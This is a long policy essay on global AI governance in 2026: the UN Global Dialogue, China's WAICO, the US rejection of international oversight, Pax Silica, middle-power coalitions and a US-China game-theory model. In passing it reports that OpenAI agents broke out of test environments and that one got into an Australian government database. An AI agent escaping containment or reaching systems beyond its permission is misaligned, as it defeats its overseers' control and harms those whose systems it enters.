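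China gives up very little by taking this position. A right to choose AI products mainly restrains governments that pressure others, and equal access would loosen controls on China. Neither would require Beijing to slow down training models or let foreigners inspect its laboratories. Fu said that governments can't give companies free rein, but he also warned that too much regulation would stifle innovation. China's support for the UN may therefore be sincere, but it isn't good evidence that China would accept limits there.

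### WAICO and the question of Chinese influence

China is also building its own institutions. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The plan's thirteen points include safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. It describes the UN as the "main channel" and refers to the Global Digital Compact (Basu, 2026, *China's Pivot on Global AI*).

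Twenty-nine states signed the agreement to create WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva session opened. Guterres attended the ceremony. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (AsiaOne, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*). Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, but the organisation was not yet fully operating (EconoTimes, 2026, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*).

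Any state may join WAICO. A Council of members will make its decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists three priorities for the organisation: building capacity, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work.

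No Western country has signed, as India's World pointed out. Several large developing countries, including India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, are also missing from SESEC's list of the first 37 members. The conference that followed the signing drew officials from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many governments were therefore interested enough to attend but did not join.

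Critics see WAICO as a way to spread Chinese influence. Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, expects Beijing to build agreement inside WAICO, then use it to coordinate positions at the UN. He argues that China wants AI governance everywhere to resemble its own system of state control. Language models built in China might help with this, since they could censor material on the right to protest wherever people run them.

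Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 adds that WAICO can matter without replacing any existing forum. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from the Central European research institute CEIAS, he argues that training officials and setting technical standards gradually changes what governments regard as normal. Members can then promote the same practices elsewhere. WAICO may also have a formal route into the UN. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, suggests that if WAICO produced binding principles, the UN could hardly leave it out of the Dialogue's deliberations.

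Chinese officials answer that WAICO responds to developing countries' requests for help. Fu says it complements the UN's work and is open to every country. Officials can also point out that its members chose to join and that Western governments have their own AI policy groups. Asia Times wrote that countries that have long followed AI rules written by others have reason to consider an invitation to help write some, even if it serves Beijing's interests.

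The charge and the answer could both be true, since a government could receive useful training and computing power from WAICO and also come to depend on Chinese systems. There is little evidence for either so far. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly gathers existing bilateral projects under one name, though she expects it to give China a standing group of supporters at the UN. Participants in a closed expert discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, said WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments. They also said it had few African participants, which is hard to reconcile with the ten African countries among the first 29.

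Membership doesn't show that a country has taken China's side, either. In June 2026, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, a U.S.-led group concerned with supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Three weeks later it signed the WAICO agreement. This fits Basu's observation that developing countries want to work with several powers and that many see value in human rights safeguards as well as state control. He wrote in May that they had not backed Beijing's new institutions. That is out of date now that some have signed the WAICO agreement, but the absence of India, Nigeria and others suggests that China is still far from winning over the developing world as a whole.

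WAICO probably won't change UN votes much, because its members make up about a fifth of the General Assembly and China already works with the much larger Group of 77. WAICO could have more influence before the 2027 consultations if its Secretariat drafts positions for governments with few AI specialists. It also makes the UN harder to defend in Washington, where the AI Action Plan calls for countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

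### Would legitimacy influence states that can ignore the UN?

Even if the Dialogue produced rules that most countries considered fair, the case for the UN would still depend on those rules affecting what the United States and China do. Broad support for a rule often fails to change how powerful states behave. In 2017, 122 states voted at the UN to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

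Unlike the makers of nuclear weapons, AI companies want to sell their products to everyone. This helps coordination because a government can refuse to buy a system that fails an audit, and if a hundred governments used the same test, companies would have a strong commercial reason to pass it. The Roadmap's guidelines for public-sector AI are therefore more promising than they look. Governments could apply them without permission from Washington or Beijing, creating a common practice (level 3) that would reach American and Chinese companies through their contracts.

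Buyers have less bargaining power when they have no alternative supplier. After the U.S. government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, many members of Pax Silica sought reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models, according to Tanner and colleagues. Governments with that worry are unlikely to set demanding terms. The U.S.–China rivalry helps them somewhat, because a customer who dislikes one side's conditions can turn to the other, and several firms are already turning to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable. But this competition tends to improve access and prices, and it could even weaken safety if suppliers win customers by asking fewer questions.

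Reputation is another possible source of influence, though it probably works better on China than on the United States. The United States voted almost alone against appointing the Scientific Panel's members in February 2026, so another lopsided vote would be unlikely to change its position. China has told developing countries for years that the UN should lead. If they asked it through the Dialogue to report serious AI incidents, refusing would be embarrassing. But Beijing could weaken the request before it was agreed, which is easier in consultations that work by consensus.

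Purchasing power and embarrassment do little to govern the training of frontier models. A company can train a dangerous model before it has sold anything, and the governments best placed to stop it are those of the United States and China. The experts in the closed discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the two countries first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also agreed that American participation would make any international forum more likely to succeed.

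## The United States' case against global governance of AI

The Trump administration argues that governments may cooperate on AI as they see fit, but that no international body should control it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made this argument at the UN Security Council in September 2025, at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and at the Security Council again in September 2026. His position allows more cooperation than its slogans suggest, although it hardened over that year.

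### What Washington rejects and what it accepts

In 2025, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI and said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control." According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council on Artificial intelligence*, he also praised "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen". That autumn, the US government told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive".

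In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI". He also named the Dialogue as one of the forums that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", according to the White House text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Dialogue had by then held only its launch meeting, which the United States skipped, so his criticism could not have been based on a full session.

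By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, and France had called a Security Council meeting on the risks of frontier AI. Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (NYU Center on International Cooperation). The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported that he rejected any global system for controlling superintelligence, saw no grounds for a pause and wanted countries to write their own rules (*ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*). The day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump had called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" in his speech to the General Assembly (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

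Kratsios rejected both central control and global governance of AI in 2025, and a year later he also warned against talks that might lead to either. This is awkward for the Dialogue, which has "governance" in its name, because the word can mean anything from an inspection agency to an agreed definition of an incident.

The United States has been less strict in practice than in these speeches. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke at the Geneva session, though Tanner and colleagues describe the American presence there as working-level. According to Brookings, the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations, including China, in signing the New Delhi summit's declaration. In June 2026, a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards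 but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports "likeminded nations working together" on AI that reflects their shared values. In September 2026, Washington agreed to set up the incident channel with Beijing, a larger commitment than it could be asked to make at the Dialogue.

The United States is therefore willing to coordinate quite closely with other countries. Its main conditions seem to be that it chooses its partners and that no outside body gains authority over it.

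The Biden administration had taken a much friendlier tone at the UN. It held a signature event on AI during its Security Council presidency in December 2024, according to the United Nations' *Ministerial-level briefing on artificial intelligence (AI)*. At the event, Britain's representative thanked the administration for its leadership on AI governance (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*).

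### Would central control slow useful AI?

Kratsios argues most often that global governance would delay AI's benefits. He says AI can't lead to a brighter future "if it is subject to bureaucracies and centralized control", and compares it to nuclear power, a source of abundance that the world abandoned for decades. He also argues that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competitors and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

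This argument has considerable merit. If a hospital gets a useful diagnostic tool two years late, patients may die in the meantime, and large companies can afford compliance lawyers more easily than small ones. Mistakes would also be harder to notice under a single worldwide rule, because no country would be trying anything else. Nabil argues on similar grounds in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that a single agency could not deal well with the variety of problems AI raises. But he wants the UN to update its existing institutions instead, which is still more than Washington would accept.

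The comparison with nuclear power is weak evidence about international bodies, because high building costs, national regulators and public fear did most to slow the industry. Accidents caused much of that fear. After the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum and Italy closed its plants. AI companies that want to avoid a similar backlash have an interest in preventing a disaster in any country, which is a reason for some coordination.

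The administration objects mostly to who would hold power over AI, not to government control itself. Trump has claimed "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and his administration stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, as Roytburg reported.

### Would a universal body help authoritarian states?

Kratsios told the Security Council that overregulation encourages centralisation and makes governments more likely to use AI for "tyranny and conquest". In a universal body, the governments writing the rules would include many that censor and spy on their own citizens. Nextgov describes the White House as unwilling to let transnational organisations write standards that Russia and China could shape. The Action Plan says, for example, that Chinese companies have tried to influence international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

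The danger is greatest where governments can agree on a phrase but not on its meaning. Suppose governments used a UN text to ask developers to stop their models from spreading "harmful information". Norway might take this to mean fake election results, while China might take it to mean criticism of the Communist Party, and both could cite the same text. Even human rights groups that want more regulation than the White House have similar fears about Chinese influence.

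This seems to me the administration's best argument against giving a universal body real authority. It is weaker against a forum that only discusses AI, and weaker still against consultations that require consensus, since democracies could block a phrase like that one. But they have to attend to do so, and authoritarian governments could also block any mention of human rights.

### Who would answer to voters?

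In New Delhi, Kratsios said AI governance must serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people, and so it must be local". He dismissed international efforts as either symbolic or "a sacrifice of national self-determination". Voters who dislike their country's AI law can elect a new government to change it, but they cannot vote out a UN official. Many governments represented at the UN do not face free elections either.

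Accountability to voters is a good reason to keep lawmaking national, but it doesn't solve the problem of harm that crosses borders. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database, Australians could not vote out the American officials responsible for overseeing the company. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* argues against Kratsios that keeping the rules national also fails to protect the United States from AI harms that begin abroad. Elected governments can deal with such cases through agreements that their own parliaments approve, so the argument from accountability does not rule out treaties.

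### Would restraint cost the United States its lead?

Trump told the General Assembly he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". Kratsios describes the Action Plan as a strategy for winning the AI race. On this view, any limit on frontier AI hurts the leading country most, and the American lead over China in AI models is already narrow.

If the United States and China promised to limit training but nobody could check compliance, the promise would probably restrain the United States more, even if both governments signed in good faith. Journalists, courts and whistleblowers might well expose an American company that cheated, while a Chinese company under political orders could probably hide a violation for longer. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI scientist who supports international limits, accepts part of this reasoning. At the 2025 Council meeting,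 before he became co-chair of the Scientific Panel, he said that countries may not trust each other and that agreements must therefore be verifiable.

However, this argument applies only to limits that nobody can check. The United States could share a definition of a serious incident without giving up any computing power. Some of the people leading American AI development also want to slow it down. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed him. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called fears about AI overblown. Trump called the existential threat a "hoax", according to Roytburg.

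### Pax Silica and the offer of American technology

The United States offers an alternative built around trade. Its main diplomatic project is Pax Silica, which the State Department coordinates. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on partnership in the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips. At a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, ten members joined: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That brought the total to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and more than a dozen affiliated countries also took part.

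At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which favours a pro-growth approach to AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, presented what appears to be the same text under the name Declaration on AI Opportunity. He said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Helberg also proposed "innovation sovereignty", meaning that a country should measure its independence by its ability to contribute to breakthroughs. By this standard, a country can be independent without building every part of the technology itself, which suits the United States because it sells most of that technology.

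On 1 July, the State Department invited applications for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The money comes from the Pax Fund, which draws on money originally set aside under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking. The projects would build a platform that verifies the origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals so that they can move through customs faster. Panama's ports and customs authorities will test it first. If the platform works and spreads to other members, it would be a common practice (level 3). The Dialogue has so far produced nothing as concrete. But the platform only covers shipments of goods, so it won't help a regulator judge whether a model is safe.

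For developing countries, Kratsios announced several further programmes in New Delhi:

- loans and grants from American development agencies and the Export-Import Bank, alongside a new World Bank fund
- a National Champions Initiative to fit local companies' products into American systems
- a Tech Prosperity Corps, which will send technical volunteers abroad through the Peace Corps
- an initiative to develop industry-led standards for AI agents

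These offers address the shortage of hardware and skills that developing countries complain about at the UN, and they have larger institutions behind them than the Dialogue does. Kratsios promised buyers full control of what American companies build for them: "They build it; it's yours." That promise is more convincing for data centres than for frontier models, which buyers usually use through the developer's own service. Washington had already unsettled several Pax Silica members by delaying one of Anthropic's models.

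The membership list also does not reliably show which governments share Washington's view of the UN. Costa Rica's ambassador helped lead the negotiation of resolution 79/325, and El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the Geneva session less than two weeks after the country joined Pax Silica. Both governments evidently saw no need to choose between Washington and the UN process. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, goes further and calls the White House and its allies "lonely" in wanting faster development without ground rules from governments. The joint statement suggests they have more support than that, at least on growth, since its 35 signatories are close to the 38 founding members that WAICO had by November.

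### Does the Dialogue have the powers Washington objects to?

The Dialogue can't approve a model, inspect a data centre, fine a company or tell a government to change its laws. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied to Kratsios in 2025 that the UN's plans were not a top-down power grab and that regulation would stay with sovereign states, according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

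Kratsios's warning about "drift" answers this, because it concerns what the Dialogue might become. Some governments want something stronger. At the 2025 Council meeting, Panama called for an international regulatory framework and independent audits of AI systems, and Sierra Leone wanted global rules to limit the power of a few countries and companies. A year later, more than 20 national leaders, most of them European, called for mandatory safety rules for the most advanced models, as Roytburg reported.

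But so far, international AI governance has moved away from binding rules. The proposed inspection agency and the stronger drafts of resolution 79/325 both failed. Even a stronger Dialogue could not bind the United States without its consent. China supports a central UN role, but it also stayed out of the European-led call for binding measures.

The United States has less protection against indirect influence. If the Dialogue helped governments agree on a common audit, Brazil or Kenya could require it of every supplier, including American ones, and the White House could not veto the requirement. That possibility is a plausible reason to distrust the process, but it is not centralised control, because each government would be making rules for its own market, as Kratsios recommends.

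The choice he presents between symbolism and lost self-determination also leaves out a lot of ordinary cooperation. For example, governments coordinate radio frequencies through the ITU, one of the agencies that help run the Dialogue. The resulting rules reduce interference with American companies' satellite signals without seriously threatening American independence.

### Does American absence help China?

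In the Action Plan, the White House promises to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. CSIS argues that Kratsios's approach works against this aim because he wants to shrink their role instead of leading them. CSIS thinks Beijing sees UN governance as a chance to weaken American leadership and gain soft power, especially as the United States withdraws. Axios (2025) adds that the United States could be outside any global agreement on how to respond to an AI disaster.

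The administration's defenders think American influence comes from the country's technology rather than its role in UN meetings. *Kratsios On AI* says that Kratsios reminded the UN "who is driving the AI train globally". Kratsios says the United States will win "on the merits", and that more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live abroad. A government that already relies on American chips and models may care little about which country spoke longest in Geneva. A higher-ranking American delegation could also give the Dialogue authority that Washington doesn't want it to have.

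This defence works fairly well for a meeting that makes no decisions. Keeping its presence at working level for two days of speeches probably did the United States very little harm. The defence works less well when governments are writing a text, because taking part can affect the result. American diplomats took part in the 2025 negotiations, and the final resolution did not include the negotiated declaration they opposed. In February 2026, the United States only voted against the Scientific Panel's members, which changed nothing.

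China could supply draft wording for the next text, due from the 2027 consultations, either directly or through WAICO. If American diplomats stayed away, allies in Europe and Asia would have to challenge any wording that favoured censorship or state control, and they might drop their objections in exchange for something they wanted more. China would face one fewer strong opponent, though it wouldn't automatically get its way, because India and many other countries have their own aims.

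### What the November 2026 election could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Committees could question Kratsios and Helberg about American policy at the UN, or ask how the State Department is spending the Pax Fund. Congress could also vote to fund the UN's work on AI. Spending bills, like the AI safety laws that now look more likely, need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

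A U.S. AI safety law might affect international coordination more than any hearing. For example, if the law required companies to report serious incidents, other governments could copy the reporting form or agree to accept it, even if the United States didn't support the Dialogue.

Congress can't take over foreign policy, however. The president decides who represents the United States at the Dialogue in New York in May 2027 and how the country votes when the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact that September. The Senate can approve a treaty only if the president submits it. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so the American position will probably outlast both meetings unless he changes it. Even a Democratic president might not go much further than talks and voluntary standards, since Biden's officials also opposed new UN bodies for AI.

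## The case for smaller groups, with the UN connecting them

Supporters of a third view agree with Washington that no universal body will govern AI, and with developing countries that rules written by a few will not suit everyone. They expect smaller groups of states to write most of the rules, often together with companies and researchers, and want the UN to keep those groups in touch with each other and with the countries outside them. Some of this is already happening. At the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation saw AI governance moving on three scales at once: coalitions of like-minded states, the U.S.–China agreement on incidents, and the new UN processes where these efforts "might eventually meet".

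Speed is one reason to prefer small groups. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told the closing plenary in Geneva that AI developments would soon come monthly and then weekly, while governance still worked on a yearly cycle (the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*). Five regulators can arrange a call for the following week, whereas the General Assembly needed more than seven months to agree on the terms of a meeting.

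### The "Dialogue of Dialogues" and the Partnerships Hub

The phrase "Dialogue of Dialogues" has two meanings. The United Nations uses it for the closing plenary on 7 July, a 90-minute session in which speakers compared what they had heard over the two days. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, uses it for a proposed permanent arrangement that would connect existing initiatives and make their rules more compatible without creating a regulator above governments.

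UN officials support the general idea. Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, told the plenary that the UN could be "a reference point" for the G7, the G20 and other groups that don't include every country. Egriselda López, a co-chair of the Dialogue, said its task was to connect existing efforts, not replace them. But most of the detail comes from Chatham House.

In its version, some coalitions would consist only of states, and others would also include AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. Each would choose its own subject, so a government that objected could stay out without holding up the rest. Members would share definitions, ways of classifying risk, incident reports and methods for testing models, and other countries could adopt whatever worked.

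The UN already has an online showcase, the AI Dialogue Partnerships Hub, which it launched in May 2026. Governments, UN bodies and outside groups can submit entries, which the UN reviews against eligibility criteria. In Geneva, the Hub displayed more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives. UN Cambodia has invited entries on training schemes, technical cooperation, policy experience, research partnerships and investments, and says contributors can report their progress through 2027. A ministry looking for a partner might find one there. But a list of projects is still an exchange of views (level 1), and contributors decide whether to report that a project has stalled.

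A network for AI capacity-building, which António Guterres announced in Geneva, is closer to what Chatham House has in mind. One of its facilitators, from a Senegalese university, told the plenary that it links existing research and training centres instead of creating a new institution. Within a few months, the centres had agreed on common principles and on priorities such as access to computing power. The network was only about to start operating in July, so it has no results yet.

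Chatham House wants the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the larger scheme. That office is only one of four bodies in the Dialogue's secretariat, and two of the others, the ITU and UNESCO, coordinated the Geneva session. Chatham House would also keep holding the meetings alongside the ITU's summit to save money and attract companies, with safeguards against undue corporate influence. This would work only in years when the Dialogue meets in Geneva. A new Secretary-General takes over in January 2027 and could neglect the work, although only the General Assembly can end the Dialogue.

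The UN's record of coordinating its own AI work is not encouraging. A UNESCO official told the Geneva meeting that 66 UN entities were running 623 initiatives on AI capacity-building, and only 87 of these, about one in seven, involved more than one entity. Ryder admitted that keeping the UN's internal work coherent was a challenge. Linking the G7's work to WAICO's would presumably be harder.

Chatham House compares its scheme to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the World Health Organization. The last two comparisons are too generous, because the Dialogue has no treaty that places similar duties on governments. Under the aviation treaty, a state must tell the organisation where its own rules differ, and the International Health Regulations require governments to report certain outbreaks. The climate panel, which assesses science,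 is a closer match for the Scientific Panel.

### Who would benefit

Chatham House acknowledges that the UN could not use this approach to impose binding constraints on the United States or China, or to compete with Pax Silica or WAICO. The approach would mainly benefit countries outside the rivalry. For example, a small Kenyan company that wanted to sell a medical chatbot in Brazil and Indonesia could put it through one test that both regulators accepted, instead of paying for two certificates.

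Tanner and colleagues reported a similar view from the Brookings discussion, where one speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was as the "conductor of an orchestra", coordinating existing institutions instead of writing new frameworks. But the G7 has not agreed to follow the UN the way musicians agree to follow a conductor. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, makes a related criticism in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which is that the UN lacks explicit authority to turn these talks into action. Supporters of smaller groups can largely accept this, because they expect national regulators to supply the authority.

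Small groups can also lose interest in their own work. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has a reporting framework that asks companies to explain how they manage AI risks. The framework was updated in May 2026, on the margins of a G7 ministers' meeting, but the texts that G7 leaders issued in Évian a month later did not mention the process. A yearly UN meeting where other governments asked what had become of it might help, even without power over the G7.

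### What middle powers could do together

Middle powers are countries such as Britain, France, India, Brazil and South Korea, which have large economies or strong research but far less frontier AI than the United States or China. Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that losing access to Anthropic's Fable model caused "a major panic among non-US thinkers on AI".

One response is to pool computing power. Chatham House cites the European Union's AI Continent Action Plan, a Brazilian plan that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African initiative that builds models in African languages and charges for its services in local currencies. Partners can also combine existing components. In Geneva, the chief executive of Current AI, a public-private partnership, described an open-source chatbot that combined a Swiss model, Finnish computing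 power, Indian datasets and safeguards from an American non-profit.

Such projects can make countries less dependent on American and Chinese services, but they probably won't close the gap in the most advanced AI. Even if all other countries pooled their AI computing power, they would have less than China alone.

Middle powers could also agree on standards for one problem at a time. Chatham House suggests starting with watermarks for AI-generated content, deepfake detection, or safeguards against AI-generated sexual abuse material. Child protection looks especially promising, since G7 leaders promised coordinated measures against such material in June and Guterres proposed his child safety pledge in July. A group working on it would not need the U.S. or China to concede anything on frontier models, but it would do nothing about the risk of losing control of one.

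The same method might work for frontier safety. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), an account of the Geneva meeting by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes a study of efforts to reduce AI risk in the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The study found common ground on testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft, and reporting incidents. A group could begin with any of these, but governments that all favour testing may still want to test for different things.

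The most forceful option is for governments to deny an AI developer access to markets and resources until it passes a common safety test. According to the foundation, experts at the same event pointed out that countries on the "demand side" control markets, public purchasing, labour, energy and components that AI companies need.

It is doubtful that they would apply much pressure. The EU is the obvious candidate to lead, but in 2026 it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. The Netherlands has perhaps the best single source of leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June, and it seems very unlikely to withhold those machines from American suppliers over a safety test.

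The experts also cited the landmine ban treaty as a model, since small and medium-sized states and campaigners pushed it through without waiting for the great powers. The United States, China and Russia never joined. The treaty still achieved a lot because its members had mines to give up. Most middle powers have no frontier AI models, so they would have to influence the countries that do.

The 21 countries that called for stronger oversight of frontier AI in September 2026 are a possible coalition. The Hague Insider reported in *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) that they included some in Africa, Asia and Oceania as well as Europe. However, calling for oversight is a much smaller commitment than closing a market.

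### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to avoid choosing between a willing coalition and one that includes the two powers. It chairs the G20 in 2027, and the group's members include the United States, China, the EU and the African Union. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact", named after the city that will host the summit. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

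- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. That offer may be the most useful part of the plan, because it doesn't depend on a summit and would help governments that can't test frontier models themselves.

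Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported that neither Burnham nor his team saw AI as a priority in itself. By September, he was presenting Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chatham House had argued in August that Britain was suited to a connecting role because it has strong safety research, belongs to Pax Silica, talks to both Washington and Beijing, and reaches many developing countries through the Commonwealth.

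But the G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China can block the text. The group issued its latest statement on AI, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), in North Carolina in September under the American presidency. The statement has quite different priorities, opening with productivity, factories and small businesses. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), in which the Greek news site Enikos relays a Politico report, adds Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable to the obstacles.

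The United States might still accept a voluntary version. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 lets developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, and rules out compulsory licences. A compact that encouraged developers to accept independent testing would fit that policy. If developers in several countries accepted testing by the same methods, that would be a common practice (level 3). It would not reach level 5, because the experts would be checking companies rather than verifying that governments kept their promises to each other.

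Britain has also weakened its position by seeking an international agreement before passing a dedicated AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported. It is asking others to accept checks that it has not made compulsory at home. If the G20 effort fails, Britain will have neither an agreement nor a law that lets it set conditions for its own market. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so even a national law could affect one of the leading developers.

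Burnham's announcement did not mention the Dialogue, but the two could be linked fairly easily. The Dialogue meets in New York during Britain's G20 presidency, and one of its co-chairs is from South Korea, a G20 member. Britain could take a draft there and hear from countries that have no seat in the G20, though it isn't obliged to.

### Fragmentation, rival blocs and exclusion

Critics can fairly ask why a crowded field needs more groups. The Scientific Panel has counted over 40 types of AI governance instruments, and Chatham House concedes that its own approach could worsen the fragmentation if governments handle it badly. The think tank recommends starting with technical matters such as shared terms and compatible incident reports, which Costa Rica also proposed in Geneva. This is reasonable if new groups adopt existing terms, but if each group writes its own and the UN merely lists them,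 companies and regulators will be no better off.

Small groups may also become fixed blocs. Several Brookings participants worried that Pax Silica and WAICO together encourage people to see AI governance as a choice between two sides. Groups formed around a single problem should carry less of this risk, because a country can work with American allies on deepfakes and with WAICO members on language data. Kazakhstan already belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. But the risk grows with the stakes, and a group that handled chip controls or frontier model security would probably have to choose its members by political trust.

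I think exclusion is the most serious problem with smaller groups. According to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, only seven countries, all developed, took part in every framework that a 2024 UN report examined. Countries need diplomats, technical staff and plane tickets for each additional group. A co-chair of the human rights discussions in Geneva said that the average African participant had spent €2,500 to get there, and that others had missed the meeting because they could not get visas. Pakistan supports slowing frontier AI development but warned in September that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Türkiye wanted a UN convention instead.

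Supporters reply that groups can stay open to new members and bring their drafts to the Dialogue before finishing them. Something similar happened before Geneva, when the co-chairs briefed experts at the end of a workshop series that the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung describes. But commenting on a draft gives a country less influence than writing it, and poorer countries would still depend on the goodwill of those who wrote it. The UN could reduce this disadvantage by paying for travel and technical advice, which would probably help more than a longer list of partnerships.

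The three views of the Dialogue disagree on four questions. The first is whether Washington and Beijing can agree on anything that restrains them. The UN's supporters hope a universal forum will push them towards agreement, the Trump administration prefers to choose its own partners and terms, and supporters of smaller groups want arrangements that work even if the two never agree. The second is whether non-binding talks change what governments and companies do. If they don't, a Dialogue without powers is harmless but useless, and Kratsios's fear of "drift" makes no sense. The third, on which the case for smaller groups depends most, is whether countries can make different rules work together without making them identical. The fourth is whether shared evidence can move governments even when it points against their interests, as everyone who wants the Scientific Panel to guide policy assumes.

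## Can the United States and China agree? Their direct talks since 2024

Whether Washington and Beijing can agree on anything that restrains them depends largely on what they would have to give up. A country gives up fairly little by warning the other side about a runaway AI agent, but it could lose its lead by slowing down AI development. Two simple games from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, show why talking may be enough for the warning but not for the slowdown. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

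### A warning game and a slowdown game

In the warning game, each country decides whether to tell the other about serious AI incidents. If both do, each can react quickly and neither mistakes an accident for an attack, so each gets 4. If neither does, each gets 2. If only one does, it reveals its own weaknesses and learns nothing, so it gets 0 and the silent country gets 3. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

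| | China shares | China stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States shares | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States stays silent | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A country that expects the other to share should share too (4 against 3), and one that expects silence should stay silent (2 against 0). If p is the probability that the other side shares, sharing is worth 4p on average and silence is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Sharing is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, or when p is above 2/3. A government that puts the probability at 60 percent will stay silent, although it would prefer that both shared. If talks raise its estimate to 70 percent, it will share without any need for inspection or punishment.

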